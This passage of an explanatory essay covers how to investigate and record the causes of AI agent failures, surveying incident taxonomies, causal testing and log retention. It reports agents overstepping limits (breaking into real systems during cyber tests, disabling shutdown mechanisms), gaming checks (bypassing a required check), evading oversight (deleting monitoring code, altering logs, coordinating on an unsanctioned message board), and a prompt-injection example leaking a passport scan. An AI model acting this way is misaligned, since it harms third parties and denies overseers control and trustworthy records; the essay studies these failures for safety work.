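# Recording why AI systems fail, and how far their own explanations can be trusted

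## Why is a record of failures without causes not enough?

Failure analysis for AI systems means finding out why a system did something its user or developer did not intend, and recording the answer so that other people can act on it. It matters most for AI agents, which are systems, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Developers commonly keep logs of what their agents do. The ordered log of one run, with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, results and outputs, is called a trajectory. The reasoning text, which the model writes before or between its actions, is called the chain of thought. An engineer can usually see from the trajectory what happened, but may not be able to tell why, because two agents can act for very different reasons and leave nearly identical logs.

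*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors the model's actions. Perhaps the model was confused, and deleted the monitoring code because it was slow and the model was trying to make the software faster. Then a cheap fix should be enough, such as a pattern-matching filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them. Or perhaps the model meant to escape monitoring, in which case it will find a way round the filter and the company needs sturdier, more expensive protection. The log shows the same delete command and file name in both cases. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson discuss a similar example, in which a coding agent puts a bug into its own monitoring code. They point out that either explanation would call for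 a response, but the fixes would be very different.

A failure is an outcome in which an AI system did not do what its user or developer intended, whether or not harm followed, so the deletion counts as one even if somebody restores the file a minute later. "Incident" is narrower. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses it for events involving agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. The confused agent made a mistake, since it did not recognise that the action was wrong, while the other agent committed a knowing violation, since it recognised that the action went against what the developer wanted and took it anyway. Model forensics is the attempt to tell such cases apart by investigating a worrying action. It produces a cause record, an entry attached to the logged failure that states why the failure happened, on what evidence and with what confidence.

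Alarming behaviour by AI systems has often turned out to have an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found benign causes. In one case, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this to confusion over which of two instructions took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once the prompt gave shutdown priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers had planted defamatory material about its developer, Anthropic. Anthropic found that the model had treated the material as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent), which it had been trained to ignore. The list comes from people arguing for this point, so it can't be used to estimate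 what share of alarming behaviours have benign causes, but it is enough to show that nobody should infer intent from a bad action alone.

### A diagnosis that changed

A failure that looks like a problem with the model can also come mainly from the test setup. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag tests, cybersecurity exercises in which a model must find hidden data on a practice network. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, arguably with reason. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). On that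 diagnosis, the main repairs are sealed networks, clearer prompts and better monitoring, although the company also said that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone to such lengths that it needed more training.

Six weeks later, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis, although the trajectories from the three incidents were the same as in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify what it is already doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed solely on the basis of what Claude said it believed. The repairs now included more alignment training and pre-release tests aimed at these behaviours.

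The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more careful in its first report on a similar incident from its own testing. It described the event and said it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

These cases are also hard to sort into confused agents and scheming ones. Mythos 5 spent most of its run getting past a series of sign-up requirements on the real internet. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents and no attempt to evade oversight. Yet an agent that persistent might treat a filter on destructive commands as one more obstacle. Whether the easy fix in the oversight-code example works therefore depends on how the agent responds when it is blocked, as well as on whether it wants to escape. A cause record that allows only "confused" or "malicious" has no place for that information.

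### What counts as a cause

The word "cause" needs a definition that somebody could test. The usual one in experimental work rests on intervention: X caused the failure if changing X, with the rest held fixed, would have changed how often the failure occurs. In symbols:

effect of X = P(failure | do(X = x), B) − P(failure | do(X = x′), B)

Here x is the value X had in the logged run, x′ is the value an experimenter changes it to, and B is everything else about the run. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of collecting runs in which it happened to differ. If the difference is zero, X had no effect given B.

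The definition refers to how often a failure happens because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the UK AISI tests. A factor can make a failure much more likely without producing it every time.

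In one experiment, Aditya and Gerson asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review which revealed that the main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. This is a failure by the definition above, whatever one thinks of the ethics, because the user had asked for the most compelling pitch possible. Replacing the surveillance content with mundane material reduced the rate to zero, while removing only the ethically related content reduced it to 35%. Both kinds of content are therefore causes, but replacing the surveillance content had the larger effect.

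For a single logged run with a warning, the smaller effect gives only a probability that the ethical content made the difference. Out of every 100 runs, 65 contained a warning, and about 35 would have contained one anyway. The ethical content therefore made the difference in about 30 of the 65, or 46%. (This assumes that removing the content never causes a warning.) An entry that reads "cause: ethical concern" overstates the certainty for any particular run, which is one reason to include a confidence level in a cause record.

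Even with the rest held fixed, a test can miss a factor's effect. When Aditya and Gerson changed only the client's country, from Myanmar to Sweden, the rate of whistleblowing stayed the same. After they removed several of the other motives, the same change lowered the rate. A stronger factor can mask a weaker one, so a factor that shows no effect under one set of conditions may still have one under another. Nor can a failure be divided into separate shares for each cause. If it needs two conditions, removing either one prevents it entirely, so the full effect can be attributed to each.

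### Three answers to the same question

Someone who asks why the agent deleted its monitoring code may want to know what triggered the deletion, what happened inside the model, or how the company came to have an agent that would do this. Suppose the agent was told to cut a web service's response time, and a performance report put the monitoring module at the top of its list of slow components.

The trigger is then the instruction together with the report. If an engineer takes the module off the list and reruns the agent, the deletions stop. The computational cause is in the processing between prompt and action, where the model internally represented the file as slow code but not as a safeguard. If a researcher could change that representation directly, the deletions would stop as well. The origin is earlier, in training, design or organisation. Perhaps training rewarded faster programs and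 never penalised removing other people's code. Perhaps someone at the company gave the agent permission to edit the files that monitor it. Different training or narrower permissions would also have prevented the deletion.

All of these answers can be true of the same deletion, but different people can act on them. The engineer can rewrite the prompt this afternoon, while a change in training may have to wait for the next model. A malicious deletion would also have a trigger, a computation and an origin. Whether the agent recognised that it was doing wrong is a question about the computation, which an investigator cannot determine directly from the log. Ezell and colleagues make a related division into contextual factors, cognitive errors and system factors, and also treat them as complementary.

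People who dispute why an AI system failed often treat different kinds of explanation as if they compete. In July, Anthropic weighed an operational failure against an alignment failure, as if more of one meant less of the other. By the end of August, it named both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists an open network connection and a prompt that denied its existence as part of the trigger. The company described the models' handling of evidence as motivated reasoning and suspected that the origin lay partly in flawed training environments, meaning practice tasks that a model could pass by cheating or could not pass honestly.

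The evidence for these three answers is very uneven. The connection was certainly open, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened otherwise. On the computation, Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes more confident than its internal state. The origin is the least certain. For the August post, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat, and in simulated tests that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Training of this kind can therefore produce such behaviour, but it is unclear whether it did so in Mythos 5. When Anthropic searched for the source of the biased reasoning in September, it found no definitive root cause, and the rate of such reasoning had not risen over the course of training.

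### When the agent explains itself

The quickest way to fill in a missing cause would be to ask the agent or read what it wrote at the time. A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it behaved as it did, written during the run or afterwards. It is faithful if it names what actually produced the behaviour, and merely plausible if it sounds right but doesn't.

The agent in the example might have written, "I removed this module because it was slowing down requests." A confused agent would write that, but so might one that wanted to get rid of the monitor, and the sentence fits the log in both cases. We can distinguish them with the test from the definition of cause, by making the module fast, changing nothing else, and running the agent again. If the deletions stop, the explanation was probably faithful. If they continue at the same rate, speed was not the reason. An unfaithful explanation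 need not be a lie, since a model may produce a reasonable-sounding account without access to what caused its behavior.

Aditya and Gerson ran into this problem in the email experiment. When Kimi K2.5 justified its actions, it endorsed many motives at once. Ethics was not the one it cited most often, although removing the ethical content had a larger effect than any other single change.

In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer while stating that the maintainer was simulated. If believing this were the whole reason for the attack, good evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 pieces of such evidence to the model's working summary and reran it in a simulated environment. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked, that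 an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. It mostly stopped only when they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The stated belief was therefore at best a small part of the cause, or the edits changed the model's answers without changing what it relied on during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish the task shapes the belief. They also say they could not have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought. The chain of thought is a very good source of guesses about the cause, but it does not by itself confirm any of them.

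### What other fields write down

Aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have long had formal systems for reporting accidents and near-misses, and their investigators look for causes as well as events. Ezell and colleagues describe the scheme used in aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act itself, the preconditions for it, unsafe supervision, and influences from the organisation. An investigator who stops at the pilot's error has covered only one of these levels. Investigators need to know the causes to work out what would prevent a repetition, and sorting the causes from many reports reveals patterns that no single case does.

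A record that describes only events can group together failures with different causes. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025) of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. One happened after the vehicle braked unexpectedly, and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database without enough context may list both as collisions with similar injuries and the same broad technical cause, even though an engineer would have to make a different repair for each.

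Most public records of AI incidents list failures without establishing their causes. Several draw on news reports, which seldom include trajectories or chains of thought, so their maintainers have little evidence of what caused a failure. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one such monitor. Its entry on the Claude incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has fields for the industry, the affected parties and the type of harm, but not for the cause. An AI-generated summary dated 1 September attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments, though Anthropic had publicly added motivated reasoning and recklessness as causes the day before.

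## What kinds of cause can be recorded?

Unlike the OECD's monitor, some databases have fields for causes. They use cause codes, which are labels from a fixed list, so that people can count failures and compare them. The coder, the person or language model that assigns the codes, can only choose from that list. If the list has no entry for careless management, the counts won't show any, even if it was common.

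The easiest way to see how the main lists differ is to code one failure under each. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel in Lisbon. The agent can browse the web and read and send the user's email. One hotel's web page contains instructions, hidden from human visitors, for AI agents to send the guest's passport scan to a stranger's address. The agent finds the scan in the user's mailbox and sends it.

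### Goals, methods and failures

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, of harm or near harm involving AI systems. Its *List of taxonomies* has one scheme for types of harm and two for causes. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* describes one of the two, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which is designed for people who classify incidents without access to the system that failed. GMF has codes for the system's goal, such as translation, the technology inside it, such as a neural network, and the technical cause of the failure, such as limited training data.

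Coders can be nearly certain of a system's goal, because news stories usually mention what the system was for. The stories sometimes mention the technology, but they rarely reveal the technical cause of the failure, so an expert has to infer it.

Pittaras and McGregor work through a case in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal, translation, is clear from the reports. The coder then looks up earlier translation failures in the database, such as gender bias in Google Translate, to see what technologies those systems used and what went wrong. The coder also draws on experts and a news report that mentioned neural networks and the difficulty of Arabic dialects, and arrives at distributional bias (roughly, skewed training data) and limited training data as possible causes. The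 method is sensible, but its result is a guess because nobody has examined Facebook's model.

Each inference also depends on the one before it. Suppose, for illustration, that a coder is 95% sure of the goal, 80% sure of the technology given that goal, and 60% sure of the cause given that technology. The chance that all three are right is only 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%. Consulting earlier incidents is also risky. If an early guess influences ten later ones, the database will show eleven incidents with the same cause, which looks like much more evidence than it is.

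In GMF, coders mark each code as "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning probable. They also attach the passages that support the code and can add their reasoning. In roughly the first 12% of the database, Pittaras and McGregor found that the two marks were about equally common.

The counts on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page only partly fit the expected fall in certainty from goals to technologies to technical causes. Coders have marked a goal as potential in only three cases. For technologies, the five most common known codes have been used 233 times in total, and the five most common potential codes 138 times. But for technical causes the figures are 232 and 110, so coders seem at least as confident about causes as about technologies. One reason may be that some cause codes, such as "Unsafe Exposure or Access" (47 known cases), are closer to descriptions of the failure.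 A journalist can establish that a system exposed private data without knowing why it did.

That code is also the obvious choice for the passport leak. An engineer who saw it would probably restrict what the agent can reach, which is a good idea. But GMF covers technical causes, so it has little room for the attacker. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it fits badly where people do harm with a system that works as designed, as with many deepfakes. It is also hard to apply to long-running incidents, since the system may go through several versions, each with its own technology and faults.

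### Who, whether on purpose, and when

The other causal scheme in the database comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an MIT collection of 1,725 risks extracted from 74 earlier frameworks. The scheme has three fields. Entity records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, intent records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each field also has an "other" option, and the coder must choose exactly one value per field.

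The scheme is simple enough to apply to almost anything, but it was designed for risks that might occur and loses a lot of information when coders apply it to failures that did. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 958 of 988 incidents (97%) have the timing code "post-deployment", so the code does little to distinguish one failure from another. The definition counts a vulnerability caused by a coding error as a pre-deployment risk, and presumably many of the 958 incidents involved faults that existed before release. The codes seem to mostly reflect when the harm happened rather than when the fault arose.

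The intent field can record a person's intention even when the entity recorded as the cause is an AI. The definition's example of an intentional risk is an AI system that somebody has programmed to act deceptively. The page lists 416 incidents as intentional, but only 281 as caused by humans and eight by "other", so at least 127 must be coded as both "AI" and "intentional". Those codes don't establish that the AI systems meant to cause harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the same scheme, classes 51% of incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

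A coder can't record both causes of the passport leak. A human intentionally planted the instructions. An AI system sent the scan, and neither its user nor its developer expected it to. "Human, intentional" suggests finding the attacker and taking down the page, while "AI, unintentional" suggests repairing the agent. "Other" is arguably the most accurate choice of entity, since Slattery and colleagues now define it to include risks from the interaction between humans and AI, but it doesn't suggest a particular remedy.

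Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme simplifies, and they used "other" for 21% of the risks they coded. In the incident database, "other" accounts for less than 1% of entity codes. Incidents may be easier to attribute because they are more concrete than risks. But a language model assigned the incident codes, and it may choose definite codes more readily than people do. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool, which stores a short justification for every code. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us* page warns that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation of the results.

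*Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025) criticises categories like these as incomplete and too broad, since "human" covers the attacker, the developer and the company that bought the system. Its own taxonomy, based on 202 privacy and ethical incidents, separates these three and divides the life of a system into four stages instead of two. Many of the incidents came from poor organisational decisions or breaches of the law. In the passport case, a coder could use this taxonomy to record that a travel company gave the agent access to its customers' mailboxes without a proper review. But the coder would have to know about that decision, and the paper found that developers and the organisations that use AI seldom report their own incidents.

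### System, context and cognition

Ezell and colleagues designed their scheme for failures of AI agents and for investigators who have access to the logs. They borrowed the idea that an accident has a chain of causes from HFACS, a scheme used in aviation. In HFACS, the chain runs from the pilot's unsafe act back through its preconditions and supervision to the airline as an organisation.

Ezell and colleagues have three levels:

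- System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text and tool calls between the model and the outside world.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular run. They include the definition of the task, the tools available and the information that the agent uses or needs.
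- Cognitive errors are flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action.

To illustrate cognitive errors, they imagine an agent adding payments to a web application. It might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation), or fail to realise that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution). They stress that these labels describe visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

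Cognitive errors correspond roughly to HFACS's unsafe acts, and contextual factors to its preconditions. System factors replace both supervision and organisation, but don't cover everything those two levels do. For example, a coder can record that the scaffolding failed to filter malicious text, but has no code for a manager's decision to cancel the security review that would have caught the failure.

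The scheme works well for the passport leak, as expected, since Ezell and colleagues use a very similar example. Here the codes can all apply at once. The scaffolding let the hidden text through, so its developer could improve the filter. The web page was malicious, so whoever runs the agent could block it. The agent had more access to email than a hotel search needs, so the user could reduce that access. The model misinterpreted the text as part of its task, so the company that trained it could train it to treat such text differently.

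A real case of this type was EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify the email as a contextual factor and weak filtering as a system factor. They could not determine the cognitive failure without Copilot's chain of thought and detailed logs. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

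The boundaries between levels aren't always clear. A reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a factor wherever it best helps to identify a fix. This works well for investigating a single incident but less well for counting many, because two coders with different fixes in mind will put the same factor under different headings.

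### Where the run went wrong

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, classify failures by where they appear in a trajectory. They have ten codes under three headings:

| Heading | Codes |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong context, insufficient context, overlooked context, instructions not followed |
| Control flow | Stopping too early, failing to stop, repeating steps |
| Action | Action that contradicts the reasoning, incorrect tool call, error while a tool runs |

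MAST and AgentRx are other schemes for labeling agent runs. Their main advantage is that an annotator can work from the trajectory alone, without knowing how the model was trained or who approved its permissions.

The passport leak would probably count as wrong context, which covers the use of irrelevant, invalid or misleading information. "Instructions not followed" is also possible, because the user only asked for a hotel. The leak would not count as an action that contradicts the reasoning, because the agent decided to send the scan and then did so. The email tool did what the agent told it to, so the engineer can concentrate on the step where the agent read the page instead of debugging the tool.

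But knowing where a run went wrong doesn't fully explain why. An agent that relied on an out-of-date price list would also get the code for wrong context, yet the fix would be fresher data, which does nothing about hidden instructions. The codes describe the trigger and perhaps a little of the computation, but not the origin. A company that relied on them would therefore tend to repair prompts and tools and leave its training and permissions unchanged.

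### Mistake or knowing violation

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes mistakes from knowing violations, following Shah and colleagues, who call the knowing kind misalignment. For example, two agents could leak the passport at the same step after reading the same page. If one took the hidden text for a normal booking requirement, and the other recognised that the user would not want the scan sent to a stranger but sent it anyway, they would need different repairs.

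If the leak was a mistake, labeling text from web pages as untrusted and training the model to respect the label should help. An agent that already knew the instructions didn't come from its user doesn't need the label. In that case, the company would want to block outgoing personal data regardless of what the agent decides, and to find out on which other tasks the agent does things it knows are unwanted.

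None of the other schemes has a field for this. MIT's intent code comes closest, but the intention it records may not be the AI's own. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, both agents' failures could count as failures of decision-making, one because the agent misread the user's intentions and the other because the agent put the wrong goal first.

The distinction can be hard to apply. In one case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the language model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software and save its work, but errors already in the code blocked it from saving. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, against instructions. Its chain of thought mentioned how much work the fixes would be, and it took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors. When the researchers asked it what an agent in this position ought to do, it never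 recommended leaving the errors alone, so it wasn't confused about the task. But when it could choose how broadly someone would review its work, it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

Kimi evidently meant to take the shortcut, but it is less clear whether it recognised that the developer would object. If a form offers only "mistake" and "knowing violation", the coder may treat evidence that the model meant to act as evidence that it knew the developer would object. The form therefore needs an "undetermined" option. Some cases may also have no right answer, since one part of a model's processing could drive the action while another part represents it as wrong.

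METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list of cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, though it is not a list of causes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) contained 44 cases by June. METR found 18 in its own evaluations, took 24 from public documents, and received the other two anonymously from companies. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

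Both scores measure severity in four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. A company can use the scores to judge how good its monitoring has to be. But two agents could get the same score for different reasons, one because its training rewarded cheating and the other because its instructions were badly written.

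The list also doesn't help to separate mistakes from knowing violations, because METR only includes an incident if it judges that the agent acted deliberately. METR would leave out an agent that leaked the passport by mistake. It would give a knowing leak a score for overreach, and would add one for deception only if the agent had also tried to hide the email. METR says that public reports often contain very little information, which makes incidents harder to interpret. That applies to the judgement that an agent acted deliberately as much as to the scores, and Anthropic has already had to withdraw strong claims about what its models believed.

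### The problem with a single root cause

Recording a single "root cause" for every failure can produce a badly misleading chart, even though a single field is quick to fill in and the chart looks tidy. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Ezell and colleagues quote, called for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents from developers, though it also called for the factors that contributed.

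Suppose a company has 80 leaks like the one in the example. In 20, the only fault was that nobody had filtered the web text. In 10, a filter missed the hidden instructions, and the only fault was that the agent had an unnecessary permission to send email. In the other 50, both faults were present, and correcting either one would have prevented the leak. Adding a filter would therefore have prevented 70 of the 80 leaks, and removing the permission would have prevented 60.

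If the coder has only one field for the cause and always picks the filter when both faults are present, the chart will show 70 leaks from poor filtering and 10 from needless permissions. The permission looks minor, although removing it would have prevented three-quarters of the leaks and might well be the easier fix. A coder who always picked the permission instead would report 20 and 60. Nobody can recover the true figures from either chart, but anyone with the full list of codes can produce a single-cause chart later.

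Sometimes a second cause explains why a failure was hard to repair. Pittaras and McGregor mention systems with a distributional bias that people can't properly diagnose or fix because the systems aren't transparent. A record that listed only the bias would leave out the reason it persisted.

Bi and colleagues' software collects all the candidate failures in a trajectory, with the evidence for each, and then selects as the cause the one whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. This gives an engineer with limited time a place to start, but choosing one cause is reasonable only because the other candidates stay in the file.

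### What a cause record should contain

The table below is an example cause record for the passport leak, with invented details. Its cause codes use Ezell and colleagues' three levels and add a fourth for the organisation.

| Field | Entry | Evidence and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agent emailed the user's passport scan to a stranger during a hotel search | Email log. Certain |
| First departure from intended behaviour | Step 12, where the agent adds sending the scan to its plan | Chain of thought. High |
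| Cause: context (information) | Hidden instructions on the hotel's page | Saved copy of the page. Scan sent in 17 of 20 reruns with the text, 0 of 20 without it. High |
| Cause: context (tools) | Agent could send email without approval | Permission settings. High |
| Cause: system (scaffolding) | Web text reached the model without a warning label | Source code. Scan sent in 6 of 20 reruns with a label. High that it contributed |
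| Cause: cognition (understanding) | Agent took the text for a booking requirement | Chain of thought only. Low |
| Cause: organisation | Not yet investigated | None |
| Mistake or knowing violation | Undetermined | Chain of thought fits both |
| Rival explanations | Agent knew the user would object and complied anyway | No test yet |
| Coder | Security engineer, with a language model (name and version) | |
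| Last revised | 3 October 2026. The entry of 29 September gave only the hidden instructions as a cause | |

The first departure is at step 12, when the plan changed, a few steps before the email went out. An investigator who starts from the email will look at the email tool, while one who starts from step 12 will look at what the agent had just read. Agents also make small errors and correct them. If this agent had searched for the wrong dates at step 4 and corrected them at step 6, step 4 would have been the first anomaly but unrelated to the leak. It therefore makes sense to record the first departure that the agent did not correct. Bi and colleagues give a similar reason for not automatically blaming the earliest error.

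Each cause needs its own evidence and its own level of confidence, because some causes are better supported than others. The permission settings are a matter of fact, and the reruns show that the hidden text mattered, though such reruns are possible only if somebody has kept the page as the agent saw it. The evidence for the cognitive error is what the agent wrote, which may not faithfully describe its reasoning. If the coder gives confidence as a percentage, the figures for different causes need not add up to 100%, because one leak can have several causes. But when two explanations rule each other out, such as that the agent recognised the user would object and that it didn't, more confidence in one means less in the other.

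"Not yet investigated" and "none found" are different entries. If both are left blank, anyone who counts the records will conclude that organisational causes are rare, even though nobody has looked for them.

The record should identify the coder precisely, especially if the coder is a language model. Mylius's tool sent each incident to the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so the coder could change whenever Anthropic released a new one. A recorded rise in some cause from one year to the next might then result from the change of model, and nobody could check this unless the record included the version.

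The revision date matters because diagnoses change. A good record keeps the old entry with the new one and gives the reason for the change. If Anthropic had kept a single cause field for its cybersecurity incidents, its August diagnosis might have overwritten the one from July, removing the open network connection from the record.

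## What evidence has to be kept, and can the log be trusted?

The engineer who filled in the record of the passport leak could blame the hidden instructions with high confidence because somebody had saved the hotel's web page. Much of the evidence that separates one cause from another disappears quickly, and the developer holds most of the rest, so someone has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong.

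*If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that a company keep at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. Ezell and colleagues give a longer list and match each item to their system, contextual and cognitive factors. The table below groups the main items by whether they help explain the trigger, the computation or the origin of a failure.

| What to keep | What it helps to explain |
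|---|---|
| Prompts, reasoning text, tool calls, tool results and outputs, with times | The trigger, and the step where the run went wrong. The reasoning text also suggests guesses about the computation |
| Snapshots of the file system | The trigger, because they preserve what the agent could read and change |
| System prompt, model version, and settings such as the random seed | Whether standing instructions contributed, and which model to rerun |
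| Inputs and outputs of filters and other scaffolding | Whether a safeguard failed or passed on the wrong text |
| Each tool's version, permissions, errors, and state before and after the run | Whether a tool malfunctioned, or the agent had access it did not need |
| Documentation of training, and a log of changes to the model and scaffolding | The origin |
| Continued access to the same model | The trigger and the computation, because investigators can test an explanation instead of only reading one |

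The system prompt is easy to overlook because it is the same in every conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI traced this to a change to the system prompt. Someone who had only the users' messages and Grok's replies might well have suspected the training data.

Change logs matter for failures that no single conversation can explain. An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. An investigator could read thousands of flattering replies without finding that suspected cause, because doing so requires knowing what the company had changed since the previous version.

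Tool records can fill gaps in the agent's own log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log consists of screenshots. The screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Some of this evidence is on the user's computer, so the developer would have to ask for it.

Complete logs are expensive to store and full of personal information. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping them for a default period, and for longer if somebody opens an investigation or if failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can access shopping accounts or helps with financial decisions. The incident report can contain a redacted version. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI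 also offered to store nothing for approved customers. If such a customer's agent fails and the customer has kept no log either, the cause will probably stay unknown.

Reports based on press coverage lack nearly everything in the table. For example, the AI Incident Database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to distributional bias. Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller information could show something more specific, such as whether the instructions given to human raters had biased their feedback. Developers have little incentive to publish those instructions.

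### Why a failure may not replay

Even an investigator with every item in the table may be unable to repeat the run exactly, because agents often use external services, such as websites and other companies' databases, that change all the time. If the attacker removes the hidden text from the hotel's page the day after the passport leak, an engineer who reruns the agent on the live page will see it behave well and may wrongly conclude that the page had nothing to do with the leak. A rerun can also repeat the harm, since an agent with a working email account could send the passport scan again.

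*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests, as one option, having a language model simulate the results of tool calls. This is safer, but it can make the rerun differ from the original run. The simulator may leave out the detail that set off the failure, or the agent may notice that the service is fake and behave differently. Saved results are better, but they only work until the agent makes a request that it did not make in the original run. From then on, the investigator has to simulate the results.

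An imperfect replay is still useful, but an investigator may mistake the effect of a changed environment for the effect of an edit to the prompt.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent must use to obtain a hidden piece of data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside attempt to establish what the agents did and why.

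Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 later took part in the attack. The investigators eventually had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chains of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

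The roughly 285 transcripts available on the first two visits turned out to be a poor sample. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and found that most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board.

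The investigators then repeated their check on the larger set. Out of 100 random messages, they found the exact action that had written 93, and a likely author for nearly all the rest. They estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Comparing two separate records of the same events is a good way to test whether logs are complete. The check also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully altered some of the logs.

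Some transcripts also stopped too early, and the agents' environments had sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, and filled in the steps between. An error in the order can make an agent seem to have originated an idea that it copied from another. On one reconstructed timeline, an agent seemed to have altered its log before the message board existed, but the investigators now think this is incorrect.

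OpenAI had also erased some evidence before anyone knew how important it was. Agents had gained administrator access to a shared software repository in June and were already leaving messages there. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which wiped the old messages. This was a reasonable repair, but METR saw only one transcript from before the wipe and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. If OpenAI had saved a copy of the old repository before the switch, METR could have checked this.

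### Reading the transcripts

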